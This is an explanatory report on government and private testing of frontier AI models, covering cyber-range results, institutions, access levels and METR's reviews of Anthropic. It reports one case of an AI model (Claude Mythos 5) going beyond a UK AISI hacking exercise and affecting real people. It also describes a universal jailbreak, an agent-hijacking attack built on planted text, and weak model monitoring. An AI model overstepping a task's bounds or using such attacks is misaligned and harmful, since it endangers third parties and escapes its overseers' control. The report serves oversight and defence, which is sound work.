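# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models and Shared Public Infrastructure for Cyber Defence

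## What is government testing of frontier AI, and who does it?

In government testing of frontier AI, public bodies run their own tests on the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before the developers release them. The best-established testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test for several dangers, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Since spring 2026 the main worry has been hacking, because a model that helps people find and repair software flaws can also help attackers find them.

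In one such test that spring, OpenAI gave UK AISI two versions of its model GPT-5.5 before launching it. One was close to what customers would get, and the other refused fewer requests for help with hacking. UK AISI tested the model on a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attacks and defences. This range imitates a company's internal network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GPT-5.5 took full control in one of ten attempts. (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later UK AISI post, gives the figure as three in ten.) The model failed on a separate range that simulates an industrial control system.

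UK AISI thought the model might be able to attack a small company with weak security on its own, if someone had already given it access to the network. The range had no defensive software, so the result did not show that the model could attack well-defended targets.

GPT-5.5 was then a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence. Models don't keep this label for long. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two newer OpenAI models beat a harder range in every completed run. That range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

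An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as the ten attempts on the range. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system as an adversary would. Here the target is usually the AI model or its *safeguards*, which are protections such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. OpenAI reported that when experts red-teamed GPT-5.5's biological safeguards before launch, persistent attempts got past the model's own training, but a separate automated filter caught the serious cases.

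Safeguards are also why the tester gets two versions. If a model refuses to attack a network, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse. CAISI, which also tested GPT-5.5 before launch, used the launch version and turned to the less restricted one when the launch version refused.

*Pre-deployment testing* is testing before release. Its weakness is that developers keep changing their models. When UK AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed the 32-step range in three of ten attempts. AISI found that a newer version did so in six of ten, and also completed the industrial range, which no earlier model had done. A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model, on one date, with the computing budget the testers allowed.

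This testing is harder than testing for a defect because the ability being tested is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Security staff look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), take malware apart and stage mock break-ins as part of their ordinary work, and criminals need much the same skills. A developer therefore cannot train the ability away without taking it from defenders too. Chemistry has the same problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions, ambiguous in purpose, that Scale AI built with the US center. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models answered most of the questions that they flagged as potentially dual-use, and how readily they answered did not correspond to the balance of risk and benefit.

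### Four public functions

Officials and companies who say that a government "oversees" frontier AI may mean that it measures models, audits companies, decides on releases, or coordinates the response to threats. In some industries, one agency does several of these things. The US road safety regulator, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws this comparison. In AI, different bodies perform these functions, and some of the functions hardly exist yet.

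Measuring a model shows what it can do under stated conditions, usually with a good deal of uncertainty, but doesn't settle whether a company should sell it. For example, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five tries on 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, plus or minus 12.9 points. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8 points. Those ranges overlap, so UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, but within the margin of error.

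An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's models, claims, controls and records against stated criteria. It can include a model evaluation, but testing a model on a cyber range cannot show whether OpenAI protects its models from theft or whether its staff follow the company's safety policy. Checking those things requires examining the company itself. UK AISI has moved some way in this direction: its website lists a July 2026 publication on red-teaming the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The United States is further from auditing developers. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they do. Such monitoring would be an audit, and CAISI's official list of duties, which covers AI systems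 in some detail, does not include inspecting developers.

Government testers supplied evidence on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI decided whether to release it. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that the safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary government review of some models before release, but it does not require developers to get a licence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. According to the same report, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The US government can therefore intervene in what a developer offers, even though its testing body has no veto.

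Coordinating a response to a particular vulnerability or attack is separate work from testing. It involves warning the people exposed and getting the flaw repaired. In Britain, different bodies do the two jobs. UK AISI measures how quickly models are improving, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, publishes advice for businesses. In the United States, the June order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director.

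People confuse the four partly because some institutions are involved in more than one of them. The NSA leads the classified measurement of models and helps with the clearinghouse. CAISI evaluates developers' products while serving as "industry's primary point of contact" in government. The risk is that the public will mistake a test for an approval. A company can truthfully announce that CAISI tested its model before launch, but the announcement doesn't show whether CAISI thought the launch was wise.

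### From safety to security

Britain started first, setting up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before deployment. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act autonomously as agents, and how well their safeguards held up. The institute also studied whether people want AI systems to behave like humans, and it funded outside researchers.

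In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. How much else changed is less clear. Its cyber work has grown a great deal, but it has also published research on subjects that aren't national security in a narrow sense, including whether chatbots misinform voters (September 2025), AI persuasion (December 2025) and the tendency of models to flatter their users (April 2026).

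Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the US AI Safety Institute to the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly, and late that year the two published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as CAISI.

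Lutnick gave his reasons in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift in the June 2026 order, away from AI safety in the sense of giving systems human values and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

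CAISI kept testing models, although Axios noted that observers had expected it to drop testing in favour of speeding up AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

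In autumn 2026, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House had begun a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. The center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its duties in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of its published evaluations use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

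The more serious change may be in what the center publishes. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is slightly too broad, because NIST's news page lists new CAISSI documents on methods, including a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its user, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the reports Congress began asking about in August were different, covering how particular AI systems had performed.

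### Claude Mythos Preview and the turn to cyber

Until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, hacking was one of several capabilities that testers examined. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. The Decoder reported that about 50 organisations had access. Anthropic also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collected the public evidence on the model.

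Public testers provided an independent check from the start, which is much of the case for having them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range. It completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025.

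Sceptics answered that Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks soon afterwards, and that its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but a much weaker reason not to worry about the ability itself. If a second developer reached a similar level within weeks, holding back one model delays others' access to that ability only briefly. The lack of a catastrophe is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that UK AISI and CAISI had deliberately reduced when testing its capabilities.

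Axios called the May testing agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first, and the June order followed within a month. Under that order, cyber capability determines which models the government should review before release.

### The institutions

The bodies in the table differ most in their legal basis. CAISI is based on a decision by the commerce secretary, although a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, according to its home page, and works with developers by agreement. Only the European Union's AI Office has enforcement powers that come from legislation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no authority over developers. CAISI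 founded it, under its earlier name, in November 2024, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists government bodies from nine countries and the European Union as members.

| Body | Function | Legal basis | Parent institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Unclassified evaluations of models for national security risks; guidelines and voluntary standards | Commerce secretary's directive of June 2025; voluntary agreements with developers | NIST, in the US Commerce Department |
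| NSA | Classified measurement of models' cyber capability; its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", subject to the voluntary review | For this task, Executive Order 14409 | US Department of Defense |
| UK AISI | Evaluations of frontier models and their safeguards; research on AI risks | No statute of its own; voluntary agreements with developers | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
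| EU AI Office | Supervision of general-purpose models, including the power to evaluate them | EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689); Commission decision of January 2024 | European Commission |
| International Network | Shared methods for measuring and evaluating AI | Voluntary cooperation, no treaty | None |

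## Why should a government test models itself?

The argument for government testing predates the current worry about hacking. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and track the results over time. They thought governments knew too little about AI to govern it. New products kept catching officials off guard, and the usual remedy of convening experts was slow and irregular. If nothing changed, they expected this knowledge gap to widen, lawmakers to respond to bad surprises with rushed laws, and companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

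The 2021 proposal called for much less access than public testers now get. According to a footnote, governments would test what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies' information. UK AISI and CAISI receive unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards reduced. The proposal therefore supports public measurement in general, but testing before release needs a stronger case.

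Five arguments go further, but some show only that someone other than the developer should do the testing, not that a government should.

### Developers have an interest in favourable results

Readers should discount a developer's report on its own model somewhat, even when nobody at the company is dishonest, if three premises hold. The first is that the developer makes money by releasing the model. The second is that testing involves many small choices that affect the result, such as how much computing power to allow or how to score an unclear answer. The third is that outsiders can rarely repeat the test.

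A small example comes from a review that METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", in a sample that METR already thought was too small. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

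The METR example shows only that an outside check is valuable, because METR is not a government. A government may not be the most independent outsider available, since states buy AI models and conduct cyber operations themselves. The NSA, for example, both measures models and collects foreign intelligence, and a model that hacks well would help it collect more.

This is a conflict of interest, but it differs from a developer's. An agency that hopes to use a model for hacking has good reason to measure the model's ability accurately. The conflict is more likely to distort what the agency does afterwards. It may keep a discovered flaw secret for its own use, or play down the dangers of a product it wants to buy. Governments can partly address this by assigning the published measurements to a body with no operations of its own, as Britain and the United States have done with UK AISI and CAISI,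 and by having more than one government test the same model. These steps do little for classified measurements, which outsiders cannot check.

Officials may also come to serve the industry or the politicians they answer to. Public testers recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies, and a tester who relies on voluntary access has a reason not to embarrass the developer who grants it. A new administration can redirect a testing body, as Lutnick redirected CAISI in 2025. These risks are a reason to publish methods and maintain several testers, so that a suspiciously favourable result stands out. Developers have a larger and more direct interest in the result, so the same risks are a poor reason to rely on them instead.

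### Some tests need secret knowledge

A tester must know what attackers can already do and where they get stuck to judge whether a model would make a serious attack easier. Governments keep some of that knowledge secret and will not share it with a company's ordinary staff or a nonprofit. A private tester can learn a great deal from a cyber range built from publicly known flaws, but only an agency that already knows of an undisclosed flaw can check whether a model finds it too.

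The argument is strong for a narrow set of tests. Even for those, civil servants don't have to do everything. Governments already give security clearances to contractors, so a cleared contractor could run the test as long as the state wrote it and judged the result.

Whoever runs dangerous tests must also keep the results safe. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An intelligence agency has more practice at protecting sensitive information. But government testers can be careless in other ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK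 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI hacking test with internet access switched on, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

### Comparable measurements are a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and if the supplier cannot easily exclude people who haven't paid. A published comparison of models fits the definition. Every hospital, bank and insurer choosing a model would benefit from seeing how all the candidates perform on the same tests, but each would rather somebody else paid. Developers pay to test their own models, but have no particular reason to choose the same tests as their rivals.

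Whittlestone and Clark give an example from facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems itself, found large demographic differences, and published some 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. The academics had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so public spending on measurement also helped people outside government.

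Their paper also distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Private funders are more likely to neglect monitoring, since the tenth round of a test is less exciting than the first. Monitoring can also reveal trends that no single test would. For example, if it showed that the uses of AI for attack were developing much faster than the uses for defence, a government could try to correct the balance.

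Organisations outside government already do some of this work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR is a nonprofit that relies on companies for access, and it could lose either that access or its funding. This is an argument for public funding, but not necessarily for a government testing models itself, because it could pay METR or a university to run the same tests every year.

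### A state needs knowledge of its own

Governments defend their own networks and help defend power grids, hospitals and banks. To do this well, they need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. The information developers choose to share with them may be late or incomplete.

A government that waits until a model's public launch to start testing it may be assessing old technology, because the company may already be using a newer model internally, including to help build that model's successor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR, in its work at Anthropic, found it useful to know the date when most employees got access to a new model.

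Whittlestone and Clark list three benefits of doing the work in-house. The people who do the measuring work closely with policymakers, so they are more likely to measure what policymakers need. The government gains staff who understand the technology and can advise other departments. It can also reuse its tools for new questions without going back to a supplier. In their proposal, officials would set the objectives and keep the core data and tools, and companies or universities could do some of the rest.

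A good private report is often enough for officials. But an official deciding whether to warn electricity companies about a new kind of attack may need one more test, with a different setup, within hours. That requires colleagues who have the model and know how to use it.

Standing government teams can be quick enough to test a model before its launch, as UK AISI and CAISI both did with GPT-5.5. The usual objection to government testing is that public bodies are too slow. They pay less than AI companies, hire slowly and buy computing through procurement rules, while models change every few months. Whittlestone and Clark also observed that traditional governance cannot keep pace with AI, and concluded that governments should have measuring capacity in place beforehand. Private reviewers take time too. METR spent more than eleven weeks on its autumn investigation at Anthropic, although that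 was a much broader job than testing one model. Delays do the most harm when a release has to wait for the government's result, because defenders then have to wait for the model too.

### Some developers will not cooperate

An attacker can use a foreign model, or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), as easily as a domestic product. The developers of these models may see no reason to hire an American or British auditor, so someone has to examine the models without being invited or paid by the developer.

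Customer access, the modest standard in the 2021 paper, is enough to test a foreign model on public sale. Testers can do more with an open-weight model than with most commercial ones, including training away its refusals and studying its internal workings. Private researchers can do all of this, but none has a duty to. A government can give an agency that duty, fund the work every year, and add what its intelligence services know about the developer. Lutnick gave CAISI one such duty when he instructed it to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems.

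Defenders can use the result to decide what to prepare for, but it cannot stop a release, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A government also has a new conflict of interest, because it may want a rival country's models to look bad. Bias is easy to check for in tests of open-weight models if the government publishes its method, because anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and repeat the test.

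### Which tests should a public body run?

Together, these arguments justify a good deal of public testing, but they do not settle which parts a government should do with its own staff. On that question, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine regimes for checking high-risk products and companies, including aircraft certification, the approval of medical software and the auditing of company accounts. Nearly all of the regimes are in the United States.

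They use the word "audit" broadly, so that it covers model evaluations too, and divide every audit into three tasks: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different bodies can do each task. Their method for choosing between them has three steps:

1. **Assess how critical the audit is.** It is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, if the risks are poorly understood, if a developer's claims are expensive to verify, or if the information is sensitive. For a highly critical audit, use a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
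2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** For less critical audits this matters more. The candidates need enough staff and money, the right expertise, and access to the information, or at least the means to acquire them.
3. **Match each task to a suitable auditor.** The answer may be different for developing a test and for judging its results.

The role of public bodies varies by industry. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three tasks. In telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, and the public body judges only the auditors. How much a public body can do itself also depends on market structure. It can look closely at a handful of large developers, but it needs private help once there are many audits to do.

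Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations of AI, especially those that need more than black-box access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the tester study the model's internals, and grey-box access lies in between. Stein and colleagues would leave black-box tests, and audits of companies' governance and security, largely to private firms under public supervision.

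The evidence for this is limited because the case studies describe who audits each industry, but do not measure how well the audits work or show that the four risk factors caused the arrangement. Flying, for example, could be safe for reasons that have little to do with who inspects the aircraft. The method is best used to think through a particular case in an orderly way.

The table applies it to a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to an audit of a developer's internal controls, such as protections against model theft.

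| | Test of cyberattack capability | Audit of internal controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible harm to outsiders | High | High, if a weak control lets someone steal or misuse the model |
| Uncertainty about the risk | High, and it changes with each new model | Moderate for ordinary computer security; high for control of the company's own AI agents |
| Cost of verifying claims | High: cyber ranges, skilled attackers, versions of the model with fewer refusals | High: interviews, records, observation over months |
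| Sensitivity of the information | Attack methods, some of them classified | Mostly trade secrets and details of the company's defences |
| Who should do it | Public body develops and judges the most dangerous tests and runs many of them; contractors can build ranges | Public body sets the criteria and checks the auditors; private firms collect most of the evidence |

The cyberattack test scores high in every row, so it resembles aviation. Private firms can still do some of the testing under contract. For example, a firm could check how readily the launch version of a model helps an ordinary user with hacking, because that requires no secrets and no special version of the model.

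The danger that people will mistake a test for an approval is greatest when a government does the testing, because buyers may relax more after hearing that a national security body examined a model than after a private review. The best protection is to give no pass or fail. The tester can report what the model did, how much computing power it had and what nobody tested, and leave the release decision to whoever is responsible for it. Some false assurance will remain, as it does with private reviews.

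Auditing an AI company's internal controls looks more like auditing accounts or a power company's cybersecurity, for which established methods exist. An experienced firm can find out who can copy a model's parameters, whether the AI company keeps proper logs, and whether staff follow the written policy.

The comparison does not hold for controls on the developer's own AI agents. Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. By Stein and colleagues' reasoning, such uncertainty calls for more public involvement. Cotra proposes that outside investigators gather much more evidence about how companies manage the risk and publish as much of it as they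 can.

### The best case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. The corresponding author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation devoted to such auditing. The other authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including the AI testers METR and Apollo Research, the product-safety company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Not every author endorses every claim. The author list is some evidence for the private alternative to government testing, since much of the relevant skill is outside government.

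Private testing has other advantages. A private auditor can work in several countries without belonging to any of their security services. A company may speak more freely to a reviewer who cannot prosecute it or write its regulations. A government that controls all testing can suppress an inconvenient result, so private testers are a check on the state as well as on developers.

Companies have begun to give such reviewers access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would therefore review the confidential material and share evidence and conclusions with the public. The company said evaluators need expertise and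 independence, and should not hold its shares. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 are a good test of this arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, was modest in scope. It relied only on Anthropic's internal August report on the danger that its models would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

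Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought that Anthropic's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

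The November investigation went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models itself.

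METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was a judgment, and METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

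Internal data affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to defend.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it could plausibly exceed two. One of the leading indicators in that version implied 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave little indication that the figure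 was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

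Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if the worry is that AI research is accelerating dangerously. The redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive counted. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

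Some of the missing material bears directly on policy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. But private reviews do not have to involve this much redaction. In the METR pilot with four companies, the reviewers said the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions the reviewers noted.

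Redaction matters more if one doubts the reviewer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, has too few staff and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

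METR's reviews have been so critical that the charge of bias looks overstated. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose to admit METR, could decline particular requests and decided what the public would see. Cotra had written in September that publishing evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Heavy redaction removes much of that protection, even if the reviewer is honest.

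If a legislature gave a public body the power to demand documents, the developer could no longer decide which officials saw the evidence, and those officials could act on it. Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for this reason. CAISI has no comparable power. The public might still read no more than it does now, because a public body would probably have to keep the same trade secrets.

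### Dividing the work

A public body is most needed where tests depend on classified knowledge. It should also lead the most dangerous tests of cyberattack capability, particularly those on models with reduced safeguards. If the developers of important models don't cooperate, it should make sure someone tests those models. When the government has to act on a result, by warning hospitals or changing how it defends its networks, its own staff should be able to judge the evidence.

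Governments can share much of the remaining work. They can fund universities and nonprofits to compare models regularly. Private firms can build cyber ranges, test products as ordinary customers would and do most of the work in audits of internal controls. For those audits, the state needs to set the criteria, check the auditors and have a right to see the unredacted evidence. METR already partners with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

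Limited staff give governments a practical reason to be selective about what they inspect. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. If a smaller public team tried to inspect every developer's password rules, it would have fewer people left for the tests that only a government can design.

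## How do government testers get access to a model?

Outsiders can use an unreleased model only with the developer's help. The American and British testing bodies get this help through voluntary agreements. The European Commission has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only written questions. Governments don't need permission to test open-weight models, but they usually get them at the same time as everyone else.

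### A voluntary test from start to finish

Government testers first reach an agreement with the model's developer. CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. It has since renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements are based on updated memoranda of understanding, which normally record what two sides intend to do but aren't legally binding. CAISI's agreements, including the three it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover research and testing before and after a model's release.

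The two sides then have to settle how to protect each other's secrets. The developer does not want rivals or criminals to learn how its unreleased model's safeguards work. The government may want to ask the model about an attack method that only its intelligence agencies know. In an ordinary test, the question goes to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, meaning computer systems approved for state secrets. This protects the question, but someone has to install the model there or connect it securely, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

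The developer then gives testers access, often to much more than the product. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes what two companies provided in 2025. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and use of its safety-monitoring models. Anthropic gave the US and UK governments its Claude models at different stages of development. It also let them examine its classifier, a separate system that screens for attempts to get past the safeguards.

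Evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part in CAISI's testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Their help matters most when interpreting a model's answer is harder than getting it. A machine learning specialist can get a model to write out a laboratory procedure, but may need a weapons expert from another department to judge whether it would work.

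The testers report what they find to the developer privately, so that it can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software agents. They had seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking agents, in which an attacker plants misleading text for the agent to read. The combined attack took over another user's agent about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

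Fixing a flaw that testers find can take much more than a patch. When government testers found a universal jailbreak for Claude, a technique for getting past safeguards on many kinds of request, Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture.

A fix calls for a retest, since it can fail or open a new gap. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards ran from May to August 2025, which left time for more than one round. A test in the last week before a launch does not. Under a voluntary agreement the developer still sets the launch date, so the tester may find a flaw and never get to check the repair. (The June executive order provides for a separate, also voluntary, 30-day access period for some models.)

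The public hears about this testing late, and mostly from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI and UK AISI had helped find security problems, but referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. Keeping a flaw quiet until somebody has fixed it is ordinary good practice, but it is harder to justify leaving the developer to write the only detailed account afterwards.

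### Six levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for deeper access. At the time, most outside audits of leading models were black-box. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible queries, so even if a thousand prompts fail to produce dangerous help, the next might succeed.

An auditor with white-box access can search more cleverly for prompts that break the safeguards, using the model's weights (its trained parameters) to calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer. The auditor can also alter the model's internal state directly, or train the model further to see what abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues added a category they called "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model. For example, an auditor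 who knows what the training data contained has a better idea where to look for problems.

The table divides access more finely.

| Access | Question it lets a tester answer | Security risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queries | What can a customer get the model to do? | The developer may see secret test questions, or train later models on them |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | What could the model do for someone who got past its refusals and filters? | Whoever steals the tester's login gets a model that helps with attacks |
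| Visible reasoning (the working that a model writes before its answer) | Why did the model fail? Did it notice the test? | The text may contain dangerous details, and rivals could use it to train a copy |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) | What could the model do if someone trained it for the task? | The tester may create a more dangerous model, which then needs guarding too |
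| Model weights | What is happening inside the model, and can an attack that exploits its internals succeed? | A thief can run the model indefinitely, without safeguards or monitoring |
| Company documents or staff | Are the developer's claims accurate, and do its controls work in practice? | Leaks of trade secrets and of weak points in the company's defences |

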